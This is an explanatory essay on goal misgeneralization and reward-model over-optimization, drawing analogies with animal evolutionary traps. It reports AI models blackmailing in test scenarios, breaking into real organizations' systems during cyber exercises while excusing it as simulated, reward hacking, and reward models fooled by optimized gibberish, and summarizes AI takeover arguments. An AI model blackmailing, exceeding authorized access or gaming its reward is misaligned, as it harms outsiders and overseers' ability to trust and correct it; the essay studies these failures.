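The researchers got the same improvement from examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model never has to resist temptation itself. This set was 28 times smaller than the largest set of direct examples, and the model trained on it also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate of bad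 behaviour was 19%.

Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI also helped. In one experiment, it cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was designed around blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Direct training can thus stop misbehavior in familiar situations without removing its cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. Agents that always find the coin at the end of the level present the same problem, because good results on familiar cases don't reveal which rule they have learned.

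The original blackmail only partly fits the definitions of goal misgeneralization. Claude could do what its designers intended, since a small amount of extra training was enough to get it to do so. But its goal is harder to identify. The coin-game agent consistently ran to the end of the level, while Claude misbehaved in a minority of runs on average, and the rate depended on something as superficial as its name.

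Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests can't rule out bad behaviour in untested scenarios. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, calculate how much testing is needed to measure the difference between how well a system meets the requirements it trained on and how well it meets requirements in general. Their simplest method can estimate this difference to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence, from about 3,500 new requirements and ten examples of each. The guarantee holds only if the testers draw the requirements at random from a collection that represents everything the designers want. Assembling such a collection for something as broad as ethical behaviour is an unsolved problem.

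### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four occasions on which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The models were doing exercises in which they had to retrieve a secret, the "flag", from a fictional company's computer. The testers had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a configuration error they were online.

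In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.

To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the system was real, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said the system was real for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

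They also restarted the model from just before it committed to the upload and gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger evidence. When the output included an explicit line that the model was connected to a live host on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

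Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, since the two had nearly identical names. In Anthropic's reruns, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were attempts to read data. An explicit instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

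These incidents match much of Shah and colleagues' definition. The setting had changed from a simulation to the real internet, and the models remained highly competent. They were capable of the intended behaviour, since a clear statement or instruction stopped the attacks. The definition allows a change of instructions as quick tuning. Their behaviour was consistent with the goal of finding the flag, but not with the goal of finding it without harming outsiders. For Opus 4.7, however, a mistaken belief about permission explains much of the behaviour without assuming a wrong goal.

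The remaining condition for goal misgeneralization is that the training reward was correct. If training rewarded models for finding flags by any means, the reward was misspecified and the models did what it encouraged. If the reward penalized attacks on outsiders, but the exercises seldom included outsiders to attack, "find the flag" could have survived as a proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues' definition also depends on what the reward measured, because it requires low reward, and a reward that counted only flags would not penalize a break-in.

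Anthropic's search of its training records offers some support for misspecification. Some tasks stated constraints that training did not enforce, and models came up with arguments for getting around them. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its environment was simulated. Most of these episodes came from a group of tasks whose design flaws sometimes made the intended solution impossible.

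Another experiment supports the same interpretation. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring. In a simulated exercise with no honest solution, this version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did so. However, milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as Mythos 5's training went on, and Anthropic found no single root cause. The incidents may therefore be a case of goal misgeneralization, but the evidence is much weaker than for the coin game.

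## Inputs that over-excite artificial networks and reward models

In the cybersecurity incidents, it was unclear whether the reward or the learned goal was at fault. For many AI systems, the reward comes from another trained network instead of a fixed rule such as 10 points for a coin. If that network responds too strongly to some inputs, as gull chicks do to a striped red rod, the system learns to produce those inputs. Such responses are easiest to see in image-recognition networks.

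### Building the image a network responds to most

A neural network consists of many units, each of which produces a number called its activation. In an image-recognition network, one unit might respond to goldfish and another to pointed snouts. Activation maximization is a way of building an image that raises a chosen unit's activation as far as possible. Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, describes the usual procedure:

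1. Choose a unit in a trained network.
2. Start with random noise or a photograph, and run it through the network to get the unit's activation.
3. Calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, then change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

Training uses the same kind of calculation, but it adjusts the network rather than the images. Evans compares the adjusted images to the superstimuli of animal-behaviour research because they are simplified, look unlike the training photographs and cause intense activation.

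Step 3 requires knowing every connection in the network, which nobody knows for a brain. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) tested a method that needs only the unit's responses. A program generates 20 images, records the activation for each, then mixes and randomly alters those with higher activations to make the next 20. After 500 rounds it has tried 10,000 images.

Xiao and Kreiman compared the final image $x^*$ with a set $D$ of about 1.4 million photographs. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$, their measure is

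$$\text{relative activation}=\frac{a(x^*)}{\max_{x\in D}a(x)}$$

An image with a relative activation above 1 is called a super stimulus. For a unit that detects goldfish, the best photograph in the set produced an activation of 40.55 and the optimized image 72.42, a relative activation of about 1.8. The best of 10,000 randomly chosen photographs reached only 30.67, so trying many images does not explain the optimized image's higher activation.

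They repeated the test on about 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks. In 26 of the 28 layers, the method typically found super stimuli. The two exceptions were early layers, whose units tend to respond to simple features such as lines, so photographs may already contain nearly ideal examples. *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) reports that the method also produced images that activated macaque neurons more strongly than a large set of natural images did.

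Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied activation maximization to a model that predicts how strongly each part of the human cortex responds to a video. They chose the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, and optimized a still image to maximize the region's predicted response. On a scale where zero is average activity, the model predicted +0.339 for the optimized image, +0.080 for a photograph of a face, +0.039 for a line drawing of a face and −0.020 for random noise.

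The predicted response to the optimized image was therefore about four times as large as the response to the photograph. This is weaker evidence than the goldfish result, despite the larger ratio, because Bladon and Bent compared their image with a single photograph, whereas Xiao and Kreiman compared theirs with the best of 1.4 million. Bladon and Bent also did not show the image to anyone, so a real face area might not respond as predicted. When they allowed colour, the predicted response barely changed, but the search added a fine pink and teal texture that has nothing to do with faces. The image with the highest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like.

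### Why a high score can go with a bad answer

A reward model is a network trained to predict human approval. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well.

A reward model gives an answer the score $\hat r=r+\varepsilon$, where $r$ is the answer's true quality and $\varepsilon$ is the model's error. Selecting for high scores therefore favours both good answers and overrated ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this can happen even if the reward model is accurate on average, because optimization concentrates on answers where the error is large and positive.

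Random errors would only make the improvement smaller than it looks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if quality and error are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the expected quality of an answer with score $\hat r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid\hat r]=\hat r\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

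With equal variances, half of every extra point of score is real. Quality then keeps rising with the score and never falls.

Quality falls only if the reward model makes systematic errors on unusual answers. Gao and colleagues give an example they had seen in other experiments. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and a system trained on those scores will write answers that are far too long. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on answers like those it was trained on and how well it does on answers the optimized system writes.

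### How far optimization can go

Measuring this decline with human judges would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's comparisons, optimized answers against the smaller models, and checked how the gold model scored those answers. The simplest optimization method, best-of-$n$, samples $n$ answers from the language model and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest.

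They measured optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The second formula is for reinforcement learning. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ is how strongly over-optimization pulls it back down. Taking $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ purely for illustration, the best-of-$n$ formula gives:

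| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing among more answers helps up to about 148 answers, then does harm. Gao and colleagues developed the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it with 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was gentler. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

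Developers can collect fresh comparisons during training and retrain the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the optimization into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. Going from 8 rounds to 16 would add only as much as going from 1 to 2. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization, but with diminishing gains.

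More data also has diminishing returns, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They derive a limit on the improvement in true reward that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization has nothing more to gain from the data and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

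To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, fitted the best achievable gold score well, although $\log M$ did about as well for the smallest reward model. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

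### Gibberish and the wrong drawer

Current reward models still make large errors of this kind. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to find poor answers that score highly, and it succeeded against reward models as large as Nemotron 340B. Adding these answers to the training data made the reward models more robust.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched beyond ordinary language for text that would score highly on a reward model ranked first on a standard benchmark. The model gave GPT-5's answers an average score of +17.48 and the optimized gibberish +43.78. All 800 gibberish samples outscored GPT-5's answer to the same question. Random gibberish averaged −3.42, so the model does not overrate all unfamiliar text. Zhang and colleagues designed the search to leave normal language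 behind, so the result is better evidence of how wrong a reward model can be than of what ordinary training produces.

A less extreme failure may be harder to notice. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model that scores camera images. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but its rate of failure from opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward instead came from the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

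The reward model separated successes from failures well overall, because most failures involved little movement and scored low. But it gave nearly the same scores for opening the wrong drawer as for opening the right one, so training replaced low-scoring failures with openings of either drawer. A physical robot also opened the wrong drawer more often after training, in 24.2% of trials compared with 8.3% before. In simulation, Luo and colleagues almost eliminated the increase by scoring images edited to show every object that the instruction did not mention in its original place.

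### How much this resembles the gull experiments

A reward model's preference for longer answers closely resembles a gull's preference for oversized eggs. The comparisons used to train the model contained no answers long enough to show that length can be a fault, just as no gull ever found an egg of twice the normal size. In both cases, a response shaped within one range keeps rising outside it. In image generators, the exaggeration is visible. According to *NormGuard* (2026), training them on predicted human preferences can produce over-sharpened pictures with unnatural lighting and a colour bias.

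The gibberish does not exaggerate anything recognizable, and its score did not rise steadily with length. In one version of the experiment, the first seven-eighths of the text scored about +7 on average, while the full text scored above +30. Peak shift depends on smooth curves, so it does not explain a jump like that. Some adversarial images are even less like a red rod, because they differ from an ordinary photograph only by changes too small for a person to notice.

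Whether people can recognize the exaggeration may depend on what the search can change in the input. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, researchers optimized text and images to increase language models' stated preference for them. The resulting text was readable and described sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. The images looked like noise to people, though models described one as showing "adorable kittens and cats, baby pandas". Fortune (2026) reports that such images also made a model less likely to end a conversation.

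Another difference is that a search process builds these inputs. Nobody designed asphalt to attract mayflies, and the ethologists who made model heads and eggs tested far fewer objects than the 10,000 images that Xiao and Kreiman used for a single unit. Nobody has searched as thoroughly for what a gull will peck at, so the extreme results from networks don't show that networks are easier to mislead than gulls.

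In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) simulated what happens when a search process designs the surroundings of an agent with fixed preferences. The agent moves around a grid, looking for cells that meet needs such as safety, belonging and esteem. Each cell has a salience, which determines how attractive it is, and a rate at which it meets the need. At first, more salient cells meet needs faster. Lehman then added cells that were very attractive but met the need for belonging slowly. The agent preferred them, spent longer on them and met fewer of its needs overall.

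In a second experiment, a program adjusted the belonging cells to maximize the agent's engagement, roughly the time it spent meeting needs instead of wandering. Engagement and the number of needs met rose together at first. Then the program produced a grid full of attractive cells that worked slowly, and the number of needs met fell. Optimization had created a severe trap. However, Lehman programmed the agent to follow salience, so the simulation illustrates his concern about social media but isn't evidence of how people behave.

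### Is the reward or the learned goal at fault?

When a language model writes extremely long answers because the reward model scores them highly, it receives a high reward, unlike a system whose goal has misgeneralized. Over-optimization is therefore closer to reward misspecification than to goal misgeneralization. Gao and colleagues class it as a special case of specification gaming, also called reward hacking.

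In the drawer experiment, a robot that skilfully opened the wrong drawer looked much like an agent that runs past a coin, but the two failures needed different fixes. Using the correct reward was enough to prevent the increase in wrong-drawer failures, while the coin-game agent already had the correct reward and needed to train on levels with the coin in other places.

The reward model, however, is also a trained network that makes errors on unfamiliar inputs. Shah and colleagues' definition covers any learning system, so a reward model that reliably ranked answers by length instead of quality might count as goal misgeneralization. The high scores for gibberish probably would not, because they don't fit any other task the reward model could be doing competently. In both cases, the language model trained on those scores would be doing what its reward encouraged.

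## Do trapped animals meet the definition of goal misgeneralization?

Whether a failing AI system has a bad reward or the wrong goal depends on what its training rewarded. To ask the same question about a trapped animal, we have to decide what counts as its training, reward and goal.

### What plays each part

| In the animal | In the trained system | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral environment | Training situations | Good |
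| Fitness | Reward | Weak |
| Evolved response | Policy | Good for fixed responses, weaker for learned ones |
| Cue | Proxy goal | Weak |
| New environment | Deployment (use after training) | Fairly good |
| Nothing | The designers' intention | None |

Fitness is a poor match for reward. A program calculates the reward at each step, and training uses it to adjust a single policy. Nothing calculates fitness, and selection changes which kinds of mayfly make up the next generation rather than adjusting an individual mayfly.

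An animal perceives a cue, whereas a system brings about a proxy goal. The polarized light from a road is a cue, and the matching goal would be something like "reach a surface that reflects horizontally polarized light". Some proxies are means rather than signs. In the game of keys and chests, the agent needs a key to open a chest, but the key does not indicate where a chest is. Similarly, sex is a means to offspring, whereas sweetness is a sign that food contains energy.

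The animal's new environment corresponds fairly well to deployment, except that selection continues there, whereas developers often stop training a policy before deploying it in a new setting. The tree-chopping agent was an exception, since it kept learning throughout.

Shah and colleagues distinguish between what designers want, the objective they build into the system, and the objective that best describes what the system does. Nothing in evolution corresponds to the first of these, so for an animal the "intended goal" can only mean fitness.

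### Changed appearances and changed consequences

Langosco and colleagues say a distribution shift can affect an agent's observations or the transition dynamics, the rules that determine what its actions lead to. Robertson and Hutto think a trap can form in three ways, which fit this division well.

Planting shrubs in a poor habitat makes it more attractive to birds without changing what happens to those that settle there. This is a shift in observations. The agent that had learned to reach yellow lines faced a similar shift when it encountered a yellow gem.

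Spraying a forest for insects changes the consequences of settling there but not how the forest looks, which is a shift in transition dynamics. The agent that visited coloured spheres faced the same kind of shift when the experimenters gave it a partner that visited them in a wrong order. Following the partner was as easy as before, but it now led to penalties. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten, both observations and consequences shift.

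The coin game is harder to classify. Moving the coin doesn't change the rules of the game, but running right no longer ends at the coin. The screen also looks different, because the coin now appears partway along the level.

Both fields also require that a better option is available. An animal that can't reach better habitat is not in a trap, and Langosco and colleagues put the coin only where the agent could reach it.

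### Six cases

Shah and colleagues chose their examples of goal misgeneralization using three tests:

1. The system behaves well in the training setting and badly in the new one, with no further training in between.
2. It visibly keeps clear abilities in the new setting.
3. There is some non-trivial task that it does almost perfectly in the new setting, so an observer can call that task its goal.

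Applied to animals and people, the tests give different verdicts:

| Case | Good before, bad now? | Abilities kept? | Attributable goal? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull chick pecking at a red rod | Barely | Yes | If a simple response counts | Doubtful |
| Mayfly laying eggs on a road | Yes | Yes | If a simple response counts | Passes on behaviour |
| Hatchling crawling steadily to a lamp | Yes | Mostly | If a simple response counts | Passes on behaviour |
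| Hatchling circling under lamps | Yes | No | No | Capability failure |
| Person overeating sweet food | Yes for health, unknown for fitness | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| Person using contraception | Yes for fitness | Yes | Yes | Passes, if fitness is the standard |

The gull chick does badly only in that the rod gives it no food. The experiments lasted half a minute and counted pecks; they did not measure growth or survival. It is also unclear which goal to attribute to the chick, since the rod may resemble a worm more than a bill.

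The mayfly loses all its eggs, so it clearly passes the first test. It is also almost perfect at choosing the surface that polarizes light most strongly, which received nearly all the landings in the Hungarian counts.

However, Shah and colleagues' full definition also requires that the system could do the intended task well after a little tuning, and nobody can retrain a mayfly. If a mayfly cannot distinguish a road from water by any of its senses, laying eggs on the road is a capability failure. Likewise, an agent that could recognize a coin only beside a wall would show a capability failure if it missed a coin elsewhere.

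A sea turtle hatchling that crawls to a lamp is following a rule that used to lead it to the sea, even when the moon was over the land. Witherington (2022) explains in *Why Are Lights on the Beach Bad for Sea Turtles?* that hatchlings head for the middle of the brightest horizon, judging brightness over a wide span close to the ground. The moon is usually higher than that, and its light spreads through the atmosphere and brightens other directions too. A lamp looks bright because it is close, but it lights little of the rest of the scene.

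Light pollution may partly impair a hatchling's abilities. Wooley, Keiner and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Artificial Light on Orientation of Hatchling Loggerhead Sea Turtles*, filmed hatchlings from 21 nests in South Carolina with an infrared camera. The hatchlings crawled faster in moonlight than under low or high light pollution. Still, crawling more slowly in a definite direction is very different from crawling without one.

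A hatchling that circles resembles the sphere-visiting agent that Shah and colleagues tested with its view turned upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, so they classed this as a capability failure. In that game, an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, while one that competently follows the wrong partner scores far below zero.

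Circling is not always a failure, though. *Study finds why baby leatherback marine turtles can't 'see the sea'* (2022) describes research by Samantha Trail and Michael Salmon of Florida Atlantic University. Leatherback hatchlings have eyes 10 to 100 times less sensitive than those of loggerheads, and they circle more on moonless nights but eventually reach the sea. Trail and Salmon think they circle to check their direction. Loggerheads seldom circled, whatever the moon's phase, so we can more safely call circling a capability failure in a loggerhead under lamps than in a leatherback on a dark beach.

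A circling hatchling also shows why the third test needs the word "non-trivial". Without it, the hatchling would pass for being good at crawling in circles, and any other behaviour would pass too, because an observer could invent a task that it suits perfectly.

Overeating is hard to classify because nobody has shown that it lowers fitness and because the goal behind it is uncertain. Many people who overeat are also trying to lose weight, so they don't pursue either goal almost perfectly. "Eat sweet food" may also be the wrong description of the goal, since volunteers in the feeding study ate more on the ultra-processed diet even though both diets offered the same amount of sugar.

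Contraception meets the criteria most easily. People who use it keep all their abilities, including, in most cases, the ability to have children if they stop. They can also state their goals. In the Swedish records, smaller families left fewer descendants, so the behaviour scores badly on fitness.

People who use contraception, unlike the mayfly, have not mistaken one thing for another, but the definition of goal misgeneralization does not require a mistake. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for Alice's meetings with friends. During the pandemic, it knows that she would prefer a video call but still tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant, so it pursues the wrong goal despite understanding the intended one. The comparison with contraception fails on the question of whose wishes count, because the assistant acts against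 Alice's wishes, while a couple using contraception act on their own.

### Does a mayfly have a goal?

One objection to three of these verdicts is that a fixed response is not a goal. *Understanding, Assessing, and Resolving Light-Pollution Problems on Sea Turtle Nesting Beaches* (Witherington, Martin and Trindell, 2014) describes experiments in which David Ehrenfeld used blindfolds to control the light reaching each eye of adult green turtles. The turtles seemed to turn until the light was equally strong in both eyes, and far simpler organisms steer by light in the same way. Such a mechanism would take a turtle to the sea or to a lamp without representing either. On this view, saying that the turtle wants to reach the light adds nothing to the description of the mechanism.

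Both founding definitions of goal misgeneralization depend only on behaviour. Shah and colleagues suggest that even image classifiers can have misgeneralized goals. One program meant to recognize skin cancer responded to the rulers in the photographs, and another told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. By that standard, reaching polarized light can be an animal's goal.

Shah and colleagues took this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it the intentional stance. It means treating a system as though it had beliefs and desires when that helps predict what it does. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), the stance implies roughly that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

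Langosco and colleagues' definition looks more objective because it compares two probabilities, but the answer depends on the weights that an observer chooses beforehand. Suppose that a hatchling might be trying to reach any of 100 places, each with a weight of 0.01. If it were trying to reach the lamp, it would leave the track we observe with probability 0.5, and no other destination fits the track. Then

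$$p_{\text{agt}}=0.01\times0.5=0.005$$

Suppose that the rule "turn until both eyes receive equal light" also produces this track with probability 0.5, and that no other fixed routine fits. If the rule has a weight of 0.1, then $p_{\text{dev}}=0.05$, and the calculation favours classifying the hatchling as a device by a factor of ten. For the same track, a weight of 0.001 gives $p_{\text{dev}}=0.0005$, and the calculation favours classifying it as an agent by a factor of ten.

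*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures depend on the assumptions built into their definitions of goals and agents. Inspecting a system's internal states does not settle the question either, because someone still has to interpret them. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further by questioning whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents in principle, since an observer can usually interpret a system as an agent in many ways.

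It may be more useful to ask how goal-directed an animal is than whether it has a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), for example, measures how far a system can be seen as optimizing a goal. For animals, one sensible measure is how many ways they can reach the same result. A person who runs out of contraceptive pills can buy more, use another method or abstain, while a mayfly has one response to one kind of light. Treating polarized light as the mayfly's goal helps us predict where it will land. Unlike knowing a person's goal, it gives us little basis for predicting what the mayfly would do if that response stopped working.

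### Why a proxy can be the best thing to install

Langosco and colleagues point out that proxies, such as food in the case of people, are often easier to pursue than the goals they stand in for. Singh, Lewis and colleagues made the same point earlier, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They also showed that an agent with limited abilities can score higher on the true measure if it learns from a different measure.

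Their method keeps two measures apart. Fitness $F$ scores an agent's whole life, while the reward $r$ is what the agent learns from at each step. The best reward is the one whose learners end up with the highest fitness on average:

$$r^*=\arg\max_r\;\mathbb{E}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $h$ is the life history of an agent that learns from $r$ in a randomly chosen environment. The candidate rewards include one based directly on fitness, so the best reward does at least as well as that one. The experiments tested whether the best reward does better than the fitness-based one.

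*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes simulated agents that lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent's fitness rose by one each time it ate. Drinking did not raise fitness, but an agent could not eat while thirsty. After it drank, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step.

They tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best reward based on eating alone also penalized thirst. Fitness was highest when a hungry agent's reward was 0.04 lower per step if it was also thirsty, and only a narrow range around that value helped. Some rewards made relieving thirst so attractive that the agents ate too rarely.

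In another experiment, food appeared only inside two boxes, which stayed empty for the first 10,000 of an agent's 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives "playing" with the boxes, so they already knew how to get the food when it appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to begin learning how to get it then.

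The largest difference came from a simulated bird that looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. It could see a worm only when it was standing on it, and each time it ate one, a new worm appeared in a different corridor. Singh and colleagues counted the worms it ate in 10,000 steps:

| What the bird learned from | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
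| Mostly doing things it had not done recently, plus eating | 408.7 |

The bird that learned only from eating did worse than chance because it wrongly assumed, when planning, that its current view showed it everything relevant. It got stuck expecting worms where it had found them before, but a reward for novelty kept it searching.

If a different reward makes up for an agent's limits, it should stop helping when those limits disappear. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) confirmed this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, using a bird that could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Eight steps were enough to reach a worm from anywhere on the grid, and a bird that planned that far did as well with a reward for eating as with any other. When the bird planned fewer steps, the novelty reward helped, in some cases as much as planning two steps further.

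However, the novelty reward only partly made up for a bird's inability to keep track of where it had already looked. In the version with hidden worms, a bird that could keep track ate about 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the bird with the novelty reward.

The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about people, in a passage that Singh and colleagues quote. They argued that someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by trying to leave as many as possible. Someone without that understanding would do better to value intermediate things such as eating and sex. Real animals are far from understanding the world that well.

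### Is a proxy an error?

In the simulations, the thirst penalty was not an error, although thirst was not part of fitness, because agents without the penalty ate less in the environment for which the researchers had chosen the reward. An excessive penalty was an error from the start, because it lowered fitness in that environment.

A well-chosen penalty could also become harmful if the environment changed. Suppose thirsty agents became able to eat. An agent with the penalty would probably keep walking to the water and lose time it could spend eating. Further learning would not correct this, because the reward it learns from still favours drinking. The fault would arise from combining an old reward with a new environment, so nobody could have found it by testing the agent in the old one.

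Similarly, a mayfly that lays its eggs on a road, an evolutionary trap, makes a mistake in the sense that another available choice would have left it more offspring. This doesn't imply that selection shaped its response poorly.

These results do not justify the proxy in the coin game, because Singh and colleagues searched for a reward that would help a limited learner, while the coin-game agent already had the correct reward and learned a proxy anyway. Nothing suggests that "go right" earned more in training than "get the coin" would have. The designers also wanted the agent to reach the coin wherever it was, so the policy was wrong by their standard even before anyone moved the coin, whereas the mayfly has no designer's standard to meet.

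Singh and colleagues also pair the terms differently from the table of counterparts. They match an AI system's reward to the pleasures and discomforts that evolution built into an animal, and treat fitness as the outside measure by which selection favoured some of these over others. Someone who overeats sweet food gets plenty of the pleasure that they learned from, so the case now looks more like reward misspecification than goal misgeneralization. The same goes for contraception, to the extent that people have sex for pleasure or closeness. The new pairing does not change how the mayfly is classified, because it does not learn where to lay its eggs and so has no inner reward mediating between its behaviour and its fitness.

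## What evolution's record says about the goals of AI systems

People who eat ice cream or use contraception are following inner rewards that evolution gave them. Some writers on AI safety take these habits as a warning that an AI system trained for one goal may end up pursuing a different one. Critics have disputed the comparison for years, and both sides argue almost entirely about humans.

### The argument and its two conclusions

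The contraception example comes from evolutionary psychology. In *The Moral Animal*, quoted by Econlib (2010), Robert Wright argues that people's love of sex, and then of the resulting babies, was enough to get them to reproduce until contraception arrived.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up such examples in two essays of November 2007. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, he calls ice cream a superstimulus because it has more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why selection didn't make people want fitness itself. Early brains could not foresee that eating fat now would help them live through the winter, so selection gave them immediate rewards, such as a pleasant taste. When human ancestors later evolved the ability to plan, they used it to get the same rewards.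 Planning for those rewards took a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain around a desire for fitness.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) generalize the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training searches for a network that scores well on some objective. The network may itself work by searching, for instance by comparing plans, and it then needs its own objective for the comparison. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Programmers specify the training objective but not the network's own, so the two can differ. In the comparison with evolution, the human brain is the mesa-optimizer, and a decision not to have children may show that its objective differs from evolution's. A footnote calls this an "evocative analogy" that would not stand up to intense scrutiny.

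Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, rely on the comparison much more heavily in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their examples include sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value. Put together, the argument from these works runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured genes by a single standard, inclusive fitness, which counts the copies of a gene that an animal passes on through its own offspring and through relatives it helps.
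2. Selection did not give people a desire for fitness. It gave them desires for things that used to go with fitness, such as sweet food, sex and status.
3. Once people could reason and invent, they used those abilities to satisfy their desires, even when this lowered their fitness.
4. AI training also adjusts a system according to its results, and developers cannot write goals into the system directly.
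5. A trained AI system may therefore have goals that differ from its reward, and may act on them when it gets options it lacked in training.
6. Nobody can foresee what those goals will be, and almost none of the possible goals are compatible with human survival.
7. An AI system far more capable than people would achieve its goals, and everyone would die.

The weak conclusion, reached at step 5, is that an AI system's goals can diverge from its reward. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the strong conclusion, that the goals will diverge, unpredictably and disastrously. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes their statement that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their central claim, that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone.

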